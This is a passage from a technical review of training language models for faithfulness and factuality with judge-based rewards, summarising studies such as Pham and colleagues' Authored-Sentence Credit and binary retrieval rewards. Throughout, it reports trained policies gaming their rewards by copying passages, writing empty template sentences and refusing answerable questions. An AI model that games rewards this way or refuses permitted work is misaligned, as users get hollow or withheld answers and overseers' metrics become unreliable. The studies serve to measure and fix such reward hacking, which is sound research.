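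Ye and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to compare the overall quality of summaries from before and after this training. It preferred the earlier summaries in seven of eight comparisons, citing their greater detail, which the researchers considered excessive. They acknowledge that their models had dropped details to lower the risk of errors, which again fits the first prediction. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that more factual answers tend to be shorter, so a model trained on pairs of texts may learn brevity unless the two texts in each pair have similar lengths. Direct reinforcement learning on metric scores had gone worse in Ye and colleagues' early trials, where models often lost their earlier abilities unless both the model and the metric were large.

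A separate experiment measured what happens to coverage. For *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024), 13 models wrote summaries of news, reports, meetings and other texts. A large Llama model then scored how many sentences were faithful, how many key facts the summary covered and how many sentences dealt with those facts. The researchers used these scores to build preference pairs for a smaller Llama model. In percent, the results were:

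| Basis for the pairs | Faithful sentences | Key facts covered | Sentences on key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| Faithfulness only | 94.2 | 57.7 | 68.6 |
| Coverage only | 84.6 | 64.0 | 43.8 |
| Conciseness only | 87.7 | 49.3 | 89.2 |
| All three | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 |

Training for faithfulness alone hardly reduced coverage, which is evidence against a strong version of the first prediction. Adding the other two scores lowered faithfulness by about one point and raised coverage by almost four. The same Llama model helped build the pairs and graded these results, but human raters confirmed the combined version's gains. They judged 98.0% of its sentences faithful, up from 90.2% before training, and coverage rose from 63.6% to 69.7%.

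The quality of the judge still mattered. When a small Llama model gave each summary a single overall score, the trained model's faithfulness, as judged by raters, fell from 90.2% to 86.8%. With a large judge giving the same kind of score, it rose to 94.7%. DPO with all three scores hardly changed how much the model copied, but training a model to imitate the best summaries made it copy more.

Preference pairs may be safer partly because the summaries are fixed in advance, so the model cannot try thousands of new ones and learn which faults the judge misses. When Song, Yun and colleagues used the same feedback to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, the share of faithful sentences fell to 84.2%, lower than before training. They attribute this to the reward model's difficulty in scoring summaries accurately.

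## Answers trained to stay within retrieved passages

Researchers also use preference pairs and reinforcement learning to train models that answer questions from documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages that may help with a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. The model has more freedom in a long answer than in a one-sentence summary. It can quote the passages, combine them, add something from memory, or decline to answer.

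The obvious reward is the share of an answer's sentences that an entailment judge accepts. For an answer $y$ with sentences $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and retrieved passages $P$, it is

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(y_s, P) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big],$$

where $g$ is the judge's probability that the passages support the sentence. The question does not appear in the formula, so an answer can earn the full reward without answering anything. Pham and colleagues ran the most detailed study of this reward, with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model as the judge.

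### Why the reward favors copying

Pham and colleagues count a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also occurs in the passages. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words are copied, and "authored" otherwise. A copied sentence can still contain a mistake in its remaining words, but mistakes are much rarer in copied sentences than in authored ones.

Suppose an answer has $n_c$ copied sentences and $n_a$ authored ones, and the judge accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and $s_a$ of the authored ones. The number of accepted sentences is then $n_c s_c + n_a s_a$. Dividing by $n$ and writing $\rho = n_c/n$ for the share of copied sentences gives

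$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a).$$

If the two acceptance rates stay fixed, the reward is linear in $\rho$, with slope $s_c - s_a$, the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for copied and authored sentences. When an untrained Qwen3.5-9B model answered questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions that need long answers, the judge rejected 15.3% of its authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. The slope is therefore about 0.11, so replacing one authored sentence in a four-sentence answer with a copied one adds about 0.03 to the expected reward.

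People also find fewer errors in copied sentences, so a positive slope does not show that the judge is wrong. But $\rho$ can rise while $s_a$ stays the same, and the policy then gets a higher reward even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

The slope was positive for all four models that Pham and colleagues tested, on all four sets of questions where they measured it. Picking the highest-scoring of eight answers increased copying in every case, before any training. The judge also more often accepted sentences that resembled the passages without meeting the definition of copying. When the researchers sorted authored sentences by similarity to the nearest passage sentence, the judge accepted 74.8% of the least similar third and 91.4% of the most similar third.

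### What the policies learned

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. The table gives the results on ASQA, in percent except for length. Exact match, the share of the expected short answers that appear in the model's text, measures whether an answer still contains what the question asked for.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
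|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum and made the answers much worse. The copy share nearly doubled, the average answer shrank to about one sentence, and exact match fell by 18 points. After training, 81% of answers contained no authored sentence, up from 15%. This run confirms the predictions of shorter answers and more copying.

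Copying alone cannot explain the whole rise in the reward. At the acceptance rates measured before training, answers made entirely of copied sentences would have scored 95.8 on average, but the policy reached 98.9. It must also have learned which sentences were most likely to be accepted, a task that is easier when an answer needs only one sentence.

In Roit and colleagues' experiment with BBC summaries, by contrast, copying barely rose. The policy can often copy the answer to a factual question directly from a passage, and plain GRPO lacks the KL penalty that Roit and colleagues always used.

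The same training led Llama-3.1-8B to write answers with almost no substance, which confirms the prediction about empty claims. Its reward reached 99.8 while its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. Its answers followed a template, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The average answer was under eight words long, and exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. Both models were trained on the same reward, so the formula for $R$ alone could not have predicted which shortcut each would take.

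### How the penalties moved the problem

When trained with a KL penalty, Qwen3.5-9B copied about as much as it had before training. But refusals more than doubled, answers became almost a fifth shorter, and more of the supported sentences were vacuous, meaning the judge accepted them when given only the question as evidence.

The copy penalty subtracts $\lambda$ times the answer's copy share from the reward. Pham and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the gap $s_c - s_a$ on the training questions, which was 0.071 for this model, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell, but the policy began to refuse almost two-thirds of the questions.

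A refusal satisfies this reward almost perfectly because it is short, contains no copied words, and makes only one claim, that the passages lack the answer. The judge must have accepted most of these refusals, since the reward stayed at 92.0. Many of them were wrong. In one case, the question was what Linux is, what it does and why it is popular. The passages described it as a fast, reliable operating system, but the policy wrote that they did not contain the answer. Across all models and question sets, a separate language model found that the passages answered at least part of the question in 47.2% of the copy-penalty policies' 3,821 refusals.

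DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, also increased copying, even when the two answers in every pair had almost the same copy share and number of sentences. The preferred answers were probably closer to the passages in ways that a count of five-word runs misses.

Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger KL penalty would not help. In theory, the best policy under the penalty still favors whatever raises $R$, so a stronger penalty reduces the shortcuts and the real improvement together. But they tested only the standard strength of 0.04. Their argument shows that no strength would remove the incentive, but some strengths could give a better balance than others.

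### Credit for each sentence

Their own remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the comparison that GRPO makes. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests. It must not be copied, the judge must not accept it from the question $q$ alone, and the judge must accept it from the passages. The credit is

$$r_s = \mathbf{1}\big[c(y_s) < \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\;\mathbf{1}\big[g(y_s,q) < \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\;\phi\big(g(y_s,P)\big),$$

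where $c(y_s)$ is the sentence's copy share and

$$\phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln \tfrac{1}{2}}\right\}.$$

The function $\phi$ gives more credit when the judge is more confident. A sentence with a support probability of 0.5 gets no credit, one with 0.75 gets 0.58, and one with 0.95 gets 0.93.

ASC then compares each sentence with all the other sentences in the group of eight answers, rather than comparing whole answers. A sentence's advantage is $(r_s - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the credits in the group, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

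For example, a group might contain two answers of three sentences each. The first has two supported original sentences and one supported sentence that is copied. The second has two supported original sentences and one unsupported sentence. Under ordinary GRPO the rewards are 1 and 2/3, so training reinforces everything in the first answer, including the copied sentence, and discourages everything in the second, including its two supported sentences. Under ASC, if every credited sentence earns the full amount, the four supported original sentences each have an advantage of +0.71, and the copied and unsupported sentences each have −1.41.

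A sentence that fails any test always has the lowest advantage in its group, so training never reinforces it. The policy also cannot gain by deleting good sentences to keep an average up. But ASC treats an accurate quotation the same as a fabrication. It therefore suits applications where the model should explain the passages in its own words. Pham and colleagues recommend the plain reward where verbatim quotation is preferable.

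### How well the repair worked

Pham and colleagues trained four Qwen and Llama models and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. They compared ASC with three alternatives: GRPO with a KL penalty, the copy penalty, and a simpler "sentence reward" that credits every supported sentence, copied or not. All runs used the same KL penalty. The table shows averages over the five sets for two of the models. Values are percentages, except for the number of supported sentences and the length.

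| Model and training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, none | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 97 | 27.9 | 4.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 83 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| Copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 29 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 92 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
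| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 109 | 13.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 17.9 | 1.1 | 38.0 | 50 | 24.2 | 4.7 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 12.5 | 1.1 | 41.3 | 49 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Copy penalty | 12.2 | 1.4 | 15.5 | 40 | 29.6 | 7.0 |
| Sentence reward | 10.7 | 1.0 | 42.6 | 50 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| ASC | 10.9 | 1.6 | 24.8 | 55 | 13.7 | 0.7 |

The error rates come from Gemma-4-31B, a language model that was not used in training. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC reduced errors in authored sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported authored sentences by 46%. In every combination, it also copied less, refused less and wrote fewer vacuous sentences than the untrained model.

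The other methods look worse on the Qwen models than on the Llama models. For Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty lowered the error rate by almost a third, while length, refusals and the number of supported authored sentences hardly changed and copying rose by only three points. This is the best evidence in the study against the predictions that answers would become shorter and emptier, although the same training raised copying by nine points in the smaller Llama model.

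Pham and colleagues count a method as taking a shortcut if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rose by more than three points, or if length fell below 85% of its original level. By that rule, the three rival methods took a shortcut in 55 of 60 cases. With a margin of ten points, the number falls to 29, so how badly these methods failed depends on how much extra copying one is willing to accept. ASC never took a shortcut under either rule. Among the methods that didn't take a shortcut, it had the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations under the stricter rule and in eight under the looser one.

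The results also give a rough test of the prediction that errors the judge cannot detect will survive. Under GRPO with a KL penalty, the share of sentences that the training judge rejected fell by 56%, from 16.5% to 7.3%, while the error rate that Gemma found in authored sentences fell by about a third. The comparison is loose because only the training judge's figure includes copied sentences, but the difference is in the predicted direction.

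Gemma and a second language model, Mistral-Small, also compared whole answers. Neither rated any rival method above the untrained model, and both rated ASC about equal to it. Having fewer unsupported sentences therefore did not noticeably improve the answers' ratings.

### What each part contributes

Pham and colleagues removed parts of ASC one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. Removing the test for copying raised the copy share to 33.3%, above the untrained model's 28.1%. Removing the test for vacuous sentences raised their share from 13.3% to 19.1% and the error rate on ExpertQA from 3.7% to 7.5%.

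Going back to GRPO's comparison of whole answers slightly increased the number of supported authored sentences per answer, from 3.0 to 3.3, but raised error rates on four of the five question sets. Replacing the graded credit with a yes or no raised them on all five. A judge's confidence therefore seems to contain useful information that is lost when a threshold is applied.

Pham and colleagues found that training against a test for copying made sentences just below the test's limit less common, although a policy might have learned to write more of them in order to pass. Sentences with a copy share between 40% and 50% fell from 11.3% of authored sentences before training to 9.2% after it. The test still misses close paraphrases, but a separate measure of similarity found fewer of these in 17 of the 20 combinations.

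### What people found

As a check without an automatic judge, two annotators read one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version for each of 250 questions, without knowing which version had written which. They found 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.01$).

This is a reduction of about 25%. On the same model and question set (ELI5), the reduction measured with Gemma was 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%. The annotators confirmed that the sentences improved, but by less. Their test covered only one model and one question set, and it did not include the rival methods.

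In 75 comparisons of whole answers, the annotators preferred ASC 22 times and the untrained model 12 times, with the rest tied. That difference could easily have arisen by chance. They preferred ASC to GRPO with a KL penalty by 28 to 14, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

The main weakness of ASC is that it discourages justified refusals. A refusal usually earns no reward, while a doubtful authored sentence may earn some, so the trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly declined. Gemma rated the ASC answer better in only 32.3% of 181 comparisons on such questions, counting ties as half. ASC has also not been tested on models larger than 9 billion parameters, and each rival method was trained only once per model.

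### Rewards for citations

A related approach rewards a model for citing passages that support its sentences. Pham and colleagues group the citation rewards that Chengyu Huang and others proposed in 2024 with their own sentence reward, because both reward support without checking whether the model copied the sentence. The results for the sentence reward are therefore the closest available test of how citation rewards affect copying, though they do not replicate the 2024 work.

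The sentence reward lowered error rates about as much as ASC, but copying rose above the untrained model's level in all 20 combinations, by a median of 3.8 points. On ELI5, Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate rose from 4.3% to 28.2%. Scoring sentences separately therefore does not prevent copying if a copied sentence still earns full credit. Pham and colleagues also cite an earlier audit of search engines that write answers, in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and lower perceived usefulness.

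### Rewards that also require a correct answer

Other researchers report large gains from similar rewards without describing these problems. Their rewards also check the final answer against a known solution, which makes it harder for a model to score well by saying nothing.

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, trained models to diagnose heart patients from hospital records and to answer questions from the US bar examination. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a search agent, a model that writes its own search queries and reasons about the results, with a method called VERITAS. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization*, rewarded single reasoning steps with a method called FaithRL. None of the three measured shortcuts as fully as Pham and colleagues did:

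| Study | Copying | Length | Refusals | Evaluator outside the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Measured | Measured | Measured | Yes, plus human annotators |
| Tamo and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | For medicine only |
| Xu and colleagues | No main results | No main results | No main results | For older agents, not the new one |
| Gui and colleagues | No main results | No main results | Can be calculated | Known answers; unclear for the steps |

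#### Diagnoses and legal answers

EvidenceRL rewards correct format, correct answers and grounding, with grounding counted double. To score a diagnosis, a program joins the patient's main complaint and history to one other section of the record at a time, such as the imaging report. An NLI model then tests the trained model's reasoning against each combination. The score is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, and the program keeps the score furthest from zero. If one section gives +0.80 and another −0.90, the result is −0.90, whereas a plain maximum would have kept the +0.80 and hidden the contradiction. But if the first score were +0.95, the result would be +0.95 and the contradiction would still be hidden.

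For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the record rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and a combined measure of diagnostic accuracy rose from 37.0 to 54.5. The Gemma models improved much less. On the legal questions, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers that had support rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. Its accuracy went from 57.3% to 60.7%, a change well within the margin of error.

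The grounding reward seems to have worked as intended. Llama-3.2-3B had an average grounding score of 56.4 when trained with rewards for accuracy and format alone. Adding the grounding reward raised that score to 77.0 and lowered diagnostic accuracy by three points.

A policy trained to score well on an NLI model can exploit that model's bias, which untrained baselines have had no chance to do. Tamo and colleagues' argument that any bias in their NLI model affects all the methods equally, because it scores all of them, therefore does not hold for such a policy. Their results with a second evaluator are more informative. By that measure, correct, supported diagnoses rose by 1 to 16 points across five models, whereas the NLI model used in training had shown a rise of almost 30 points for Llama-3.2-3B. The second evaluator was not trained on medical data, which may explain part of the difference.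 The gap would also appear if some of the gain consisted of errors that only the NLI model used in training accepts.

A medical answer had to contain exactly five diagnoses, each with a reason, so a policy that refused or stopped early would lose reward. The policy could still fill its reasoning with phrases copied from the patient's record, and the prompt told it to use exact values from the examination. Without figures on how much the policy copied, one can't tell how much of the grounding gain came from copying.

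#### Agents that search for their own evidence

VERITAS mainly rewards the policy for an answer that matches the known one. It adds a small bonus, weighted 0.05, when the policy's reasoning makes proper use of the latest search results. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges whether the reasoning does this. The model agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples.

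The average faithfulness score, which measures use of search results, rose from 0.608 to 0.697 across seven question sets, and average exact match rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same 14-billion-parameter judge model supplied both the bonus and the faithfulness score, so only the gain in exact match is independent of the judge. Xu and colleagues used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate older search agents, so that evaluation does not show whether the newly trained agent exploited the smaller judge's mistakes.

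When the bonus applied from the start of training, the faithfulness score reached 0.766 but exact match was only 43.3%. Xu and colleagues call this reward hacking, so they introduced the bonus gradually after the first pass through the data. Exact match with the early bonus was still no lower than for an agent trained without any bonus, so the early bonus prevented an improvement rather than causing a decline. The evidence for reward hacking would be stronger if a separate judge had found that the extra faithfulness was not real.

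Their results show that a reward for following the required format can also harm faithfulness. An earlier version of the agent, trained with this reward, answered slightly more questions correctly but scored only 0.363 for using search results. It often skipped any discussion of what it had found and went straight to the next query.

An agent that chooses its own sources has further ways to raise a faithfulness reward. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a method for medical questions, warns that such an agent could retrieve too little, leaving it less to be faithful to, or so much that something is bound to support its claims. The method therefore rewards a correct answer only when an NLI model finds enough support, and it subtracts a small amount from the reward for each search.

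#### Reasoning steps supported by evidence

FaithRL trains models on questions that require facts from several documents. The training data identify which documents are necessary, and a verifier checks whether each reasoning step uses only those. Gui and colleagues also included questions that lack a necessary document, where the correct response is "I don't know".

The reward for the final answer depends on how good the model was before training. If $x_0$ was its share of correct responses and $y_0$ its share of wrong answers, a correct response earns $y_0$, an unjustified refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $x_0$. Suppose the question is answerable and the model has a probability $p$ of getting it right. Answering then pays better than refusing only if

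$$p\,y_0 > (1-p)\,x_0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0}.$$

For the untrained Llama-3.1-8B on the main set of questions, $x_0$ was 0.541 and $y_0$ was 0.328, so the model should answer only if it is more than 62% likely to be right. Refusing is therefore worthwhile when the model is unsure, but never as good as answering correctly.

The method then adjusts the learning signal for each step, counting only the supported steps when an answer has a positive advantage and only the unsupported steps when the advantage is negative. This resembles ASC, except that a step copied from a necessary document still earns full credit.

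During FaithRL training, Qwen2.5-7B's share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. Averaged over three sets of questions, correct responses rose from 67.8% to 82.4%, wrong answers fell from 16.2% to 7.3%, and unjustified refusals, which made up the rest, fell from 16.0% to 10.3%. Ordinary GRPO produced slightly more correct responses (82.8%) and only 2.8% unjustified refusals, but about twice as many wrong answers (14.4%). FaithRL thus improved on GRPO for this model mainly by declining to answer questions that the GRPO-trained model got wrong.

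These figures are more trustworthy than a judge's score because the answers are known. Needing known answers also limits the method, since most documents lack labels that identify the necessary evidence. On one test of mathematics problems not used in training, the model was 14.6 points more accurate than the one trained with GRPO, which suggests that some of the improvement carries over to other kinds of reasoning.

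### Short sources

The policies in these experiments worked from fairly short texts. Pham and colleagues supplied between one and five passages per question, and Tamo and colleagues limited their prompts to 6,144 tokens. VERITAS and FaithRL used retrieved passages or a set of documents chosen for each question. None of the experiments required answers from a whole contract or book, where judges make different mistakes.

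The prediction that answers combining scattered evidence will become less common remains largely untested. When a passage was too long, Pham and colleagues' judge split it into pieces and kept the highest score. This rule should discourage sentences that depend on more than one piece, but Pham and colleagues did not count such sentences. FaithRL and VERITAS both improved accuracy on questions that require several documents, but both also rewarded the policy for reaching a known answer. Unlike a reward for support alone, this encouraged the policy to combine evidence.

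## Training on claims checked against search results

Most questions that people ask a chatbot come with neither source passages nor a known answer. The model answers from memory, and a reward program then searches for evidence about what it wrote. The model has no access to that evidence, so it cannot copy from it. The goal shifts from faithfulness to factuality, but the judge still only compares texts, and it counts a claim as true if the search results support it.

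### From an answer to a score

The usual program splits the answer into claims, searches for evidence on each one, uses a judge to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, and combines the verdicts. FActScore did this for biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. VeriScore searches the web instead and skips unverifiable statements, such as advice. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, describes a verifiable claim as a single event or state with all the modifiers needed to identify it.

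If the program extracts $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, VeriScore combines precision $P$ and an estimate of recall $R_K$:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

$K$ is the number of correct claims that a good answer should contain, usually set to the median number of claims in answers to similar questions. With $K=20$, an answer with 12 supported claims out of 16 has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an $F_1$ of 0.67.

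Each step can bring back a fault of the older metrics. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured several of these faults in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. Two VeriScore runs on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. The lists also contained bare song titles and near-duplicates, and the judge counted each as a separate supported claim.

The search can miss evidence, and a true claim for which it finds none gets the same verdict as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the Wikipedia article about each person, precision fell by about 20 points for methods that produce long answers. Passages from the articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. A policy trained on such verdicts will probably learn to state well-documented facts rather than obscure ones, even when it could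 state both correctly.

The judging step has hardly changed from earlier entailment-based metrics. *FARCA* (2026), a training method, treats verification as natural language inference and shows the judge only the evidence sentences most similar to the claim. It converts the judge's support score $h$, between 0 and 1, into a reward of $2h-1$, so a score below 0.5 counts against the claim. Selecting by similarity can still favor a sentence on the right topic over one that would confirm or refute the claim, as it could in long documents.

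VeriScore's judge errs mostly by rejecting claims it should accept. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Egashira and colleagues found wrong rejections less harmful in training than wrong acceptances, so this is the better kind of error for a reward to make.

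The last step, combining the verdicts, has caused the most trouble in training. Precision doesn't measure how much an answer contains or whether it addresses the question.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes both problems. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason at length before answering factual questions. They found that rewarding factuality alone could make answers much shorter, because stating one fact correctly is easier than stating fifty. In another early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law instead.

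Their reward therefore has three terms:

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}].$$

The first term measures precision and the second measures detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model rates the answer $y$ above $y_{\text{ref}}$, the original model's answer. Output in the wrong format scores −1. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, but the researchers cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

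They then trained the model with different weights. These are averages over six sets of questions, with GPT-4o choosing between each trained model's answers and the original model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
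| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this comparison, the precision-only policy stated more supported facts than the original model, probably because of the 1 in the denominator. The researchers added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. An answer with a single correct claim scores 0.5, while one with 30 out of 30 correct scores 0.97. At a precision of 75%, doubling the number of supported claims from 20 to 40 raises the first term by 0.013, about twice what the detail term adds when $\lambda$ is 0.01.

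Rewarding detail improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but the policy's answers became less relevant, and GPT-4o preferred them only 36.9% of the time. The researchers found that the policy had added correct but general statements that had little to do with the question. This fits the prediction that empty or very general claims would become more common, although the added claims were often quite specific about the wrong subject.

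The relevance term largely fixed this. The main model, trained without the detail term, gained 23.1 points of precision over the original, and its responses contained 23% more supported facts. A version trained with DPO on pairs of similar length reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

VeriScore supplied both the reward and the factuality results. The researchers used different language models inside it for training and evaluation, which protects against the quirks of one model but not against faults in VeriScore's method, such as credit for duplicates and digressions. The win rate is a useful outside check, but the researchers didn't check the answers by hand because they considered it too expensive, at about $4 per answer.

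*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) shows how much the outcome can depend on the model. It measures grounding accuracy and coverage of a rubric, a list of points a good answer should include. According to one of its two judges, a reward for factuality alone raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 24% to 47%, but coverage fell from 23% to 14% and the number of claims from 21 to 15. Under the same reward, Qwen3-4B kept its coverage. A reward for coverage alone had the opposite effect on both models, doubling the number of claims in Qwen's answers and nearly halving their accuracy. A reward combining factuality, coverage and relevance raised accuracy less but did not reduce coverage.

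### Failing an answer for one contradiction

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) removed partial credit. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The judge, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer at once, along with the eight most relevant excerpts from web pages collected before training. Skipping claim extraction made scoring two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

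The argument for a binary reward is that a policy can't raise it by padding an answer. Under a graded reward, true but irrelevant claims raise the average, so a policy can score higher without fixing its mistakes. An answer with one false claim gets a binary reward of 0 regardless of padding, and the policy can improve the score only by removing that claim. An answer without contradictions already earns the maximum, so padding it only adds the risk of a contradiction.

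Chen and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of incorrect claims in long answers, the share of wrong answers to short questions, and the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general answer quality:

| Training | Incorrect claims | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO with VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
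| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The two rewards reduced incorrect claims by similar amounts, but only the VeriScore reward hurt general quality much. The policy trained with it tended to write irrelevant facts or broad statements that were trivially true. In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. An answer can therefore become much shorter with almost no loss of supported facts, which is the result that would refute the prediction about lost detail.

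Much of the improvement on short questions came from declining to answer. The trained model declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set about little-known subjects, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was about the same as before training, so training had not erased the model's factual knowledge.

A yes-or-no reward did not by itself prevent a loss of general quality, which still suffered when Chen and colleagues converted VeriScore into a pass or fail at 50%. Rewarding the share of claims without contradictions led to less relevant answers. When the same judge gave a rating from 0 to 10, the policy learned which styles the judge preferred.

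Like any all-or-nothing reward, this one favors short answers, and Chen and colleagues use the KL penalty to counter that. In one comparison, the policy collapsed into short, uninformative answers with a penalty of 0.001 but not with 0.003. Their main run with Qwen3-8B used the weaker penalty, so the safe value probably depends on the model and on when training stops. They stopped a run if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which may also have helped preserve quality.

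Another weakness is that a neutral verdict counts as a pass. If the policy invents a birthplace for an obscure painter and no retrieved page mentions where she was born, the reward is still 1. In summarization, most unfaithful material was of this kind, neither supported nor contradicted by the source. The evaluation on long answers counted unsupported claims as incorrect and still found large gains, so the policy does not seem to have relied on this loophole.

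The binary reward also produces more ties, which give GRPO no training signal. *SEVA* (2026) reports this problem in training a fact-checking model. Pham and colleagues had also found that graded credit worked better than binary credit, but they scored single sentences and had already excluded copied and vacuous ones. Graded scores may be safe once a reward prevents easier ways of getting a high score.

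A later study, *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same advantage. It trained several models with each reward and measured $F_1$ with VeriScore on five sets of questions. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the binary one. Qwen3-4B got slightly worse with either reward, while Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 with both. Luo and colleagues used the two rewards as baselines for their own method, so they had less reason to tune them. Even so, the choice between binary and graded scores mattered less in their tests than the choice of model.

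### Rewards without a live search

Searching the web for every claim during training is slow, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, check claims before training instead. Their method, KLCF, samples eight answers per question from the original model and checks the claims in them against Wikipedia. It uses the supported claims as a checklist for that question, and trains a small model on both supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true.

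During training, the policy earns credit for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for writing claims that the small model considers true. If an answer agrees with six of ten items, contradicts one and omits three, its checklist recall is 0.60 and its checklist precision is 0.86. The results for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, show why the method needs both parts:

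| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Estimated truth only | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% |

When estimated truth was the only reward, outputs again lost content. When training combined this reward with the checklist, precision rose by almost 12 points and recall did not fall. After about 20 hours of preparation, computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

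The small model receives a claim without any evidence, so it no longer tests for entailment. It can only generalize from claims that the original model made and that Wikipedia supported or refuted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reinforce the original model's mistakes. The method also cannot teach the policy new facts, which they consider a deliberate choice.

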